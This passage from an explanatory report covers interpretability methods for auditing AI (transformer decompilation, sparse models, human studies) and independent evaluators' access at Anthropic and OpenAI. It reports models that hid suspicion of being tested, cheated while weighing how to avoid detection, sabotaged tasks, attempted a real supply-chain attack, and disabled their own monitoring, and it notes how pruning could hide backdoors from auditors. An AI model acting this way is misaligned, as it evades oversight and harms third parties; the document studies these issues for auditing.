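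The first step is to rewrite the whole transformer as a program. A transformer adds the numbers for a token to the numbers for its position, but the program keeps them as separate variables. An attention head's query and key can each depend on either variable, so the program needs four `select` lines, one for each combination. A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program.

The program grows very quickly as layers are added. In a model with four heads per layer, a variable can skip the heads or pass through any one of them, which gives five versions. The multilayer perceptron can then transform each version or leave it alone, for a total of ten. The number of variables therefore grows from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 over four layers. Each head in the fourth layer may compare any of 2,000 variables with any other, which takes $4\times2{,}000^2$, or 16 million, `select`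 lines. The complete program has 16,201,616 lines, and reading it would teach a person no more than reading the weights.

The rewriting is exact only under an assumption about layer normalisation, the step that rescales activations before they enter a head or a perceptron. Huang and colleagues replace the usual formula with a simpler one:

$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta\quad\Rightarrow\quad(x-\bar{x})\,\gamma'+\beta$$

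Here $x$ is the list of activations, $\bar{x}$ their average and $\sigma^2$ their variance. The number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are weights. The original formula divides by the spread of the activations, which depends on everything in the sum, so nobody can separate the token's contribution from the position's. The replacement uses a fixed factor $\gamma'$. If the spread is 2 at one token and 4 at another, the original divides by 2 and then by 4, while the replacement might divide by 3 both times. The method works only if this change hardly affects the model's answers.

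### Pruning and named operations

The second step removes everything that has little effect on the answers. Each connection gets a switch, and switching it off replaces the information it carries with a constant. A training procedure then looks for the settings that minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{pruned})+\lambda\times(\text{connections kept})$$

The first term measures how far the pruned model's probabilities are from the original's. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter program that matches the original model less closely, so the researchers try many values. They first prune connections between whole heads and perceptrons and then expand only what is left, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines.

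In the last step, the software tries to replace the remaining tables of numbers with named operations from a small library. For example, a matrix with large numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere becomes `k==q`, which means "attend to the same token". If the diagonal is shifted by one, the matrix becomes `k==q-1`, which means "attend to the previous position". The software keeps a replacement only if the program still matches the model nearly as well as before.

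Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program gives the same answer as the model on at least 90% of random test inputs. This criterion is stricter for long answers, because one wrong number in a list of a hundred makes the whole answer a mismatch.

### The most frequent letter in "banana"

One of their tasks was to find the most frequent letter in a string. For the four-layer model, the method cut the 16,201,616 lines to three, given here with plainer names:

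```
shares     = aggregate(token)            # no selector: all tokens count equally
scores     = project(shares, same token) # ignores the start marker and separator
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

Suppose the string is "banana". With the start marker and the separator that asks for the answer, the model has eight tokens to process. The first line gives each token an equal weight, so `shares` holds the proportion of each. The second line multiplies the letters' proportions by 10,000:

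| Token | a | n | b | Start marker | Separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 3/8 | 2/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Score | 3,750 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 0 | 0 |

Softmax turns a lead of 1,250 into a probability of almost exactly 1, so the program outputs "a". The markers need special treatment because in strings like "b", the start marker, the letter and the separator would otherwise tie at a third each.

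The program never uses the position variable, so a reader can see that the order of the letters does not affect its output. Testers could not establish this for every string by trying examples. But the model may not share this property. Decompiling a one-layer model trained on the same task produced an equivalent program, which gave the right letter on nearly all test strings but agreed with the model on only 99%. Most of the disagreements were therefore probably the model's mistakes, and an auditor who read only the program would not learn of them.

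### Copying and sorting

Another model learned to copy lists in which no number repeats, such as 14, 23, 6, 9. In the recovered program, one head records which number came before each position. A second head then finds the number that followed the one the model just wrote, so after writing 23 it finds 6. A person can see from this why repeats would cause trouble, since two 23s could be followed by different numbers.

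The recovered sorting program differs from the one a person wrote for Tracr. For each number in the list, Lindner and colleagues' program counts how many numbers are no larger than it, then moves it to that position. The trained model writes its answer one number at a time, each time looking for the smallest number above the last one it wrote. No one could tell the two methods apart by testing the finished lists.

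The library had no names for the main operations in the sorting program. Huang and colleagues worked out what those operations did by looking at a matrix and at the output for a dozen sample inputs. Across all the programs they present, the software named 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the perceptrons. People had to interpret the rest from coloured charts, so the method reduces the amount of interpretation but still needs someone able to do it.

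### Why some models have readable programs

Earlier researchers had conjectured that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. Huang and colleagues tested whether such models contain the short program. They trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They used algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, and formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a fixed rule, such as having balanced brackets. They tried many designs for each task and kept the model that did best on long inputs.

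| Type of task | Model handled longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Model failed on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Size doesn't explain why some models could be decompiled and others couldn't. In one task, the model received two numbers, such as 14 and 19, and had to count from one to the other. Two models of similar size got every answer right on short inputs. On the longest inputs, one was right 99.3% of the time and the other was never right. Only the more accurate model could be decompiled, probably because a general rule fits in a few lines of code, while a patchwork of special cases that happens to work up to 50 tokens does not.

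The link between handling long inputs well and being decompilable is strong but has exceptions. When the researchers retrained the algorithmic models from ten different random starts, they decompiled two models for one task even though none of the ten handled long inputs well. For another task, all ten handled long inputs well, but they could decompile only seven. Only one of the ten counting models generalised, and it was also the only one they could decompile. Researchers can keep retraining until they get a readable model, but an auditor has to audit the model the company uses.

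A failed decompilation is, on its own, weak evidence that something is wrong with a model. In one case, the failure may have pointed to a real problem. The model was trained on a formal language that allows any string of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. It scored 100% at every length tested, but theory suggests that the language has no program of the simple kind that goes with reliable generalisation, and Huang and colleagues suspect that their test strings were too easy. However, four other models with perfect scores also failed to decompile, because they depended on the original layer normalisation.

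### Reading a program in an audit

These models have at most four layers, and each learned a single task. Even for models this small, a program with a 90% match can give a different answer from the model on one input in ten. Two of the published programs fell below the threshold, to 80% and 86%, after the software put in the named operations, although the average over all the models stayed at 95%. The compact proofs about small transformers covered the worst case for whatever an explanation left out, but a match rate only measures agreement on the inputs that were sampled.

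This matters most for backdoors. The pruning step keeps a connection only if it affects the answers to randomly generated inputs, which would almost never contain a backdoor's trigger. The connections that carry out the backdoor would look useless, so the method would probably delete them. The auditor would have a short program that matched the model on every test but contained no trace of the backdoor. The unpruned program would still contain it, but that program is millions of lines long.

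Huang and colleagues think a language model may contain short programs for particular tasks, but they don't expect one short program to describe the whole model, because its training data are too varied. Researchers have found attention heads in real language models that work like the copying program, but nobody has yet shown that this method can extract such parts.

Researchers might be able to study a small model in place of a large one if both solve a task in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test for this without having to know what that way is. They alter parts of the first model that don't affect its answers, then check whether the altered model's activations are as similar to the second model's as to the original's. They calibrated the test on transformers built from six known RASP programs.

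They then tried it on sentences such as "When Ann and Bob left the office, Bob gave the keys to", which the model should complete with "Ann". On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of models from the same family scored 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, while pairs from different families scored 0.13. One family included models of 160 million and 2.8 billion weights, so someone could study the small one and apply the result to the large one. But the test requires knowing which parts of a model affect its answers, and Sun and Toneva relied on earlier researchers who had worked that out for this task. They also point to evidence that several algorithms can fit the same model, so a program that matches well may not be the only one that does.

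### Models trained to be readable

Developers could also make models easier to read from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), the source of OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit, describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. The sparsest kept about one weight in a thousand. Across 20 simple tasks in Python code, the smallest part of a sparse model that could do a task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss.

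In one task, the model had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. The researchers found that one attention head detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the text so far. A second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. As in the "banana" program, a head that attends equally to everything computes a proportion, not a count. Two opening brackets give 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.01 in 200.

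Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a nested list with a single bracket if the list was long enough, and it did. They also made it close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. The long-list trick also worked on ordinary models of similar ability, whose internals they had not interpreted. This is some of the best evidence that understanding a mechanism can help an auditor, because the researchers' understanding led them to the test. Someone with black-box access could have run the same test, but would have had to think of trying very long lists.

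Interpreting these circuits by hand is still slow. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three, though they had picked ones that looked simple. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no such examples.

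*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, which is not the case in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and don't expect them ever to match the leading models.

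Gao and colleagues have made a first attempt to use a sparse model as a guide to an ordinary one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quote where a double one belonged. A similar edit to make it end a line with a colon had a weaker effect. They suggest building such a guide for one important kind of behaviour at a time, such as deception. An auditor would then read the sparse model, and would have to rely on the bridges as evidence that the ordinary one works the same way.

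## Experiments on people reading code and model explanations

Most of the methods described so far produce something for a person to read, such as a label, a description or a decompiled function. Researchers have run experiments to test whether reading this material makes people better at checking a system, and the results depend on what the experiments measure. Someone who has studied a lending model may feel that they understand it, be able to predict its next decision, or be able to spot a wrong decision, which is what auditors mainly need to do. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) separates predicting decisions from spotting wrong ones because a person can predict that a model will reject an applicant without noticing that the rejection is a mistake.

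### Apartment prices and a visible formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments with an easily understood model of New York apartment prices. One version of the model used only two facts about an apartment, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Another used eight facts and made almost the same predictions. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only the predicted price.

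In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model's output. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than other participants did, although copying it would have made their estimates more accurate. The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

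A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In the third, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. It came back in the fourth, except among people who saw a message pointing out the odd combination of rooms. The researchers think the formula's numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

The formula did help the researchers find the fault. They could see that the model would overvalue bathrooms, so they invented an apartment to exploit this. Their participants had the same formula but were trying to estimate prices, not to break the model. An auditor's job is closer to the researchers', so these experiments are a better argument against showing formulas to ordinary users than against showing them to auditors.

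### Taking programs apart with a language model's help

Real software takes much longer to read. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied how language models affect people who analyse compiled programs. They first surveyed 153 practitioners, about two thirds of whom used language models for this work at least sometimes. Then 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts spent a total of 109 hours analysing two programs.

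Each participant worked on two programs, with a language model's help on one of them, chosen at random. The model could summarise a function, suggest names, recognise standard algorithms, look for vulnerabilities or answer questions. It added names and comments but did not otherwise change the decompiled code, unlike the language-model decompilers that introduce errors by rewriting it.

One program stored encrypted files for several users, and participants had to explain how to read a file belonging to the administrator. The solution was to exploit one command to display a stored fingerprint of the administrator's key, then notice that the key depended on only two bytes. There were therefore only 65,536 possible keys, so a computer could try them all and compare each key's fingerprint with the stored one.

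Two researchers independently scored each written explanation from 0 to 8. For this program, five points were for the main facts, such as that the key was weak, two were for naming standard algorithms, and one was for a fully correct solution. The graders agreed on 98% of the points. Basque and colleagues then calculated

$$\text{understanding rate}=\frac{\text{score}}{\text{minutes spent}}$$

so four points after 50 minutes gives a rate of 0.08. With the model, novices averaged 0.07 points per minute, compared with 0.04 without it, a rise of about 98% before rounding. Their assisted rate was not significantly different from the experts'. Experts gained only slightly from the model, and that gain could have been chance.

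The 98% gain in rate is easy to overinterpret. A person who earns two points in 20 minutes has a higher rate than one who earns six in 75, though the second knows far more about the program. The paper also gives 0.06 as the novices' average rate in a comparison meant to cover only unassisted work, and the gain would be much smaller from that baseline. Finally, two or three of the eight points for each program were for naming standard algorithms, which the model did best. It chose suitable names for 85% of such functions, compared with 66% for people, so a novice could have earned those points by repeating its answer.

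Novices' results with the model also varied widely. They made up five of the ten participants with the highest rates, but nine of the ten with the lowest. Nine of the top ten asked the model all their questions about a function the first time they visited that function. Asking early may help, or people who grasp a function quickly may have no reason to ask again.

Experts with the model analysed some standard algorithms more than twice as fast, but they spent over three times as long on two functions written for the challenge. Participants who named more functions and variables themselves tended to understand more, while names that the model supplied had no such link. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes an analyst commit to a hypothesis about what the code does. It may also be easier to name things in a program one already understands.

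The model was least useful for finding vulnerabilities. It led three participants to report a memory error that didn't exist, and they spent more than three times the average time on the functions involved. People who used the model more for finding vulnerabilities tended to score lower, though people who were already stuck may have been more likely to try it. According to the paper, invented vulnerabilities harmed some experts too. EURECOM, one of the institutions behind the study, says in its summary that the model's suggestions misled people in about 20% of sessions. In the paper, however, the corresponding figure covers misunderstandings of every kind, which appeared in 20 of the 96 explanations, half of them by people working without the model.

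Basque and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Participants could not run the programs, as analysts normally would. The programs were under 500 lines each and not obfuscated, and participants mostly used prompts the researchers had written. The language models, such as GPT-4o, are far behind today's, so experts might now gain more. There is little other evidence of this kind. Kohli and colleagues reviewed 246 papers on AI for analysing compiled programs and say that much of the reported progress is on benchmarks rather than in analysts' actual work.

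### Judging a language model's answers

Most people who check a language model see its answers and perhaps an explanation. In Cohen, Feng and colleagues' *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved puzzles by working out the missing picture in a pattern. They answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then its explanation, and could revise their own answer each time. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. Seeing the explanation left accuracy almost unchanged, at 49%, but raised their confidence from 3.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

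Explanations were much more useful for logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. Eighty people answered ten questions each with help from an AI system that was right about six of them. Those who saw a language model's explanation agreed with 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, so their overall accuracy was

$$0.6\times89.2\%+0.4\times47.5\%=72.5\%$$

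For people who saw only the answers, the two figures were 62.5% and 27.5%, for an accuracy of 48.5%. The explanations helped people exceed the AI system's accuracy of 60%, but people still missed more than half of its mistakes. The results may differ between the tasks because a reader can check a verbal argument against the question line by line, which is harder with a description of shapes.

The type of explanation may matter too. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, split 125 people into five groups of 25 and gave them science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were meant to be too hard for them. Each person judged eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong, and could earn a bonus for judging correctly.

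| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the model's reasoning merely persuaded them. Their figures don't quite support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as for people who saw arguments for and against. The latter group was best at rejecting wrong answers, which is the auditor's task, but each group judged only about 100 wrong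 answers, so a seven-point gap could easily be chance.

The ratings give reason not to rely on how well people feel they understand. Participants liked the one-sided arguments best and accepted the most wrong answers after reading them. When people found the model's full reasoning helpful, 56% of their judgements were correct, compared with 67% when they did not.

Giving people the evidence may be better than giving them an explanation of it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against documents. Those who received relevant passages did about as well as those with the full document, and worked faster. Those who received a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer were also quick, but they trusted the explanation too much and were less accurate. Auditors who see only an AI system's summary of confidential material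 would be in a similar position.

### Predicting what a language model will do

Explanations seem to help more with prediction. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to guess what it would say, true or not, to an altered version. For example, the original question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the altered one whether it could outrun a sports car. Participants guessed better when they could also read the model's explanation.

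Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. Justifications written after the answer helped as much as step-by-step reasoning written before it. An explanation may therefore help someone predict what a model will do even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached its answer.

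People did badly when they had to predict how one step in a model's reasoning affected another. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), 80 people read the reasoning that models had written for easy maths problems and picked which of four earlier sentences would, if deleted, change a later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

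In one example, a model working out how far James runs in a week writes that each sprint is 60 metres. The right choice for the earlier sentence this depended on was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although a reader might expect the one that gives the distance. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model started to consider what it should find first.

This is good evidence that people can't tell which sentences lead to which. But the deletion may only have changed the order in which the model wrote things down, so someone could fail the test and still know why the model reached its final answer. Levy and colleagues recommend treating such text as something to investigate, as Nanda's colleague did in the shutdown case.

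### People with interpretability tools

None of these participants examined a language model's activations. For *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built a website that lets people without a technical background examine them. It shows the output of the logit lens and lets the user drag an activation from one prompt to another. The model normally completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". If the user drags in the right activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the model answers "Paris", so that activation must have carried information about the city.

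Before building the site, the researchers ran a workshop on the logit lens for 13 philosophy students. One student gave a model the pairs "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress" and then "pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, though the model's final answer began with "co", presumably for "copilot". This could be a sign of a gender stereotype that the answer alone would not have revealed, but the student was unsure how to draw firm general conclusions about the model from such examples.

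In the main experiment, 32 people used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, a website that illustrates the parts of a transformer. A test on how language models produce text did not show which group had learned more, though PatchLens users found their session less mentally demanding. The test did not include finding a fault in a particular model, so even a clear difference would have reflected only general knowledge of language models.

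Other studies of interpretability interfaces have similar gaps. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) collected only users' subjective ratings. *ConceptViz* (2025) had 12 computer science students explore sparse-autoencoder features to see whether the interface was easy to use and helped the students understand them.

Skilled people have audited language models in blind games, but usually too few took part to show how much a particular tool helped. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the human auditors didn't use sparse autoencoders because training the autoencoders for each model would have taken too long. The researchers tried some afterwards, when they already knew which models were underperforming on purpose, and still disagreed about whether the tool would have helped.

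Newer tests of such tools, including those by Karvonen and colleagues and by Sheshadri and colleagues, often have no human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a similar change in research on explanations, where language models now stand in for human readers, and warns that these models can succeed without using the explanations. If a model can predict the answer from the question alone, its success doesn't show that the explanation would help a person.

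There seems to be no controlled experiment in which skilled people look for an unknown fault in a language model, some with a tool that reads its internals and some without. Researchers have run comparable experiments on written reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 students checked solutions to maths problems, some with planted errors, in one of four display formats. Participants for an experiment with activations would be harder to find, because they would have to be able to use the tools.

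## Audits of released models, and what outsiders may inspect

AI companies already use interpretability tools when they audit their own models before release. They don't have a second team repeat the audit without the tools, so these audits can't measure how much the tools help. But the audits examine real products whose behaviour nobody planted, and testers could hardly have made some of the findings without looking inside the models.

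### Suspicions that Claude kept to itself

Anthropic tests its models in simulated situations where they could do something dangerous. In one of them, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and also learns something compromising about the engineer. Recent Claude models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, so a model that passes by not resorting to blackmail may be behaving well only because it suspects it is being tested.

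Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders, which turn activations into English descriptions, to examine runs in which Claude neither blackmailed the engineer nor mentioned a test. Some descriptions still contained statements such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Another test checked whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files. There, the descriptions showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time, though Claude never voiced any. The figure was 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

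Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, and that the tool's errors could inflate them. A description may sometimes mention a test because the surrounding text looks like one, whether or not Claude was treating it as one. The low figure for ordinary use doesn't rule this out, since ordinary conversations look less like tests. Still, the large difference between tests and ordinary use is better evidence than any single percentage.

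### How suspicion weakens a clean record

The rule that $n$ clean tests put the failure rate below about $3/n$ assumes that the model treats a test like real use. Suppose instead that it always behaves well when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a share $a$ of the tests but almost none of its real tasks. Then only the other tests provide any evidence about real use, and the limit becomes

$$p\lesssim\frac{3}{n(1-a)}$$

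If $a$ is 16%, 840 of 1,000 clean tests count, and the limit rises only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.36%. If $a$ were 96%, only 40 tests would count, and the limit would be about 7%.

An outside tester sees 1,000 clean results either way. Written reasoning reveals only the suspicions the model states, so the tester can't estimate $a$ properly without some view of the internals. The tests the model doesn't see through are probably not a fair sample either. A scenario about an engineer with a guilty secret is more obviously staged than a request to tidy up some files, so a model may see through most of the tests for the worst behaviour and few of the others.

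Newer models have produced higher figures than 16%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider that possibility without believing it or acting on it, so the 7% in the example above is a worst case.

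Anthropic's own figure for the same model, Mythos 5.2, is 43%. It comes from the system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. The 43% is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, which means that the tools' readings connect an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

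This measure is stricter than the earlier percentages, which counted any sign of suspicion, and Anthropic used different tests, so the rise from 16% to 43% isn't a trend. Readers of the system card also have to trust three steps behind the 43%: a tool reads the activations, an investigator interprets the readings, and a judge model scores the interpretation.

The post mainly criticises Anthropic for making little attempt to estimate how much, or even in which direction, the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. Without that estimate, readers don't know how far to discount the good results. Anthropic could get one by using a steering vector to suppress the idea of a test and then counting how often the model misbehaves. This would require access to the activations, but not an understanding of how the model recognises a test.

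A model may behave worse when it thinks a situation is unreal. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

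Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as simulated. Good behaviour, however, is weaker evidence if the model may have suspected a test.

In other tests, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6 and was much more likely to produce output that misrepresented its written reasoning. Opus 4.7 didn't appear to do either. The institute warns that models' awareness of being tested and the small number of scenarios it can try limit such results.

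### Misbehaviour with and without an explanation

Another finding from Anthropic's audits began with behavior visible from outside. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a task during training, and the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that it was also considering how to avoid detection. The cheating was already known, so the tool added only a possible motive, as in the auditing game with Claude Haiku 3.5.

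The other case was the early version of Opus 4.6 that answered some English messages in Russian. One of these messages mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word came up, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". According to the descriptions, the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at five such conversations, each involving a different language, and in all of them the descriptions named the language well before the model switched to it. The researchers used the internal readings to decide where to look, but the champagne test needed only black-box access, and the final proof was in the training data.

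In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which AI agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The agents' actions were enough to show that something was wrong, and OpenAI could respond without knowing the cause, but it had no satisfying explanation. The agents might have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, or they might have had some reason to avoid oversight. The first explanation would call for clearer limits on what an agent may change, and the second would cast doubt on the agents' good behaviour elsewhere. Because the actions look the same in both cases, readings of the agents' internals might help to distinguish them, if those readings were reliable enough.

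Developers often rely on a second language model to monitor an agent by reading its actions and chain of thought. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, call an agent monitorable to the extent that such a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. AISI had warned in May that the foundations of this kind of oversight were likely to erode. By December, after tracking these foundations in AISI's pre-release tests, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. This strengthens the case for tools that read activations, since part of what monitors lose is information in the text, but it doesn't make those tools more accurate.

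### METR's access at Anthropic

Almost all of this evidence comes from the developers or from a government institute that tests models with their cooperation. Other outsiders see what a company agrees to show them. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let independent evaluators work inside their companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had a team inside the company with "employee-like access". The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wanted evaluators to see the material and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal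 tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication of their findings but can require redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first report under something like these terms, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but a similar exception let Anthropic redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they removed.

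Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic in November for the unredacted report. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She repeated METR's findings that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. She also accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that reasons against publishing the material did not justify refusing to show it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

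Redactions had mattered much less in the spring, when METR assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This may be because evidence about rogue agents gives away less to a competitor than a company's methods for speeding up research, which are among its most valuable secrets.

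The dispute in Parliament concerns internal data and documents, and nobody has asked Anthropic for its weights. Employees learn most of what they know about their company's models from such material, and seeing it counts as outside-the-box access. Some questions remained even after METR saw it, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how it fit together.

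### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" there too. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce. Each has its own subject and its own access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes these for three of the four, based on OpenAI's announcement.

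| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, copies saved during training, related training data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |
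| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including any that its tests missed | Copies saved during the run, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts, safety documentation |

Only Goodfire is assigned to interpret activations and weights. The other three will mostly study behaviour, records and documents. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to engineering help than to an independent audit.

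OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access during the six weeks, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Its researchers will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish results about such models. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

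Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assignment, with six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

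Critics object most to the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. She values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

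Her objection makes sense given how audits have gone wrong. In the game with the fictitious Oxford study, auditors who had all the training data mostly searched the wrong part of it. An engineer who remembers a strange result could save an auditor weeks of searching, whether or not the auditor has an interpretability tool.

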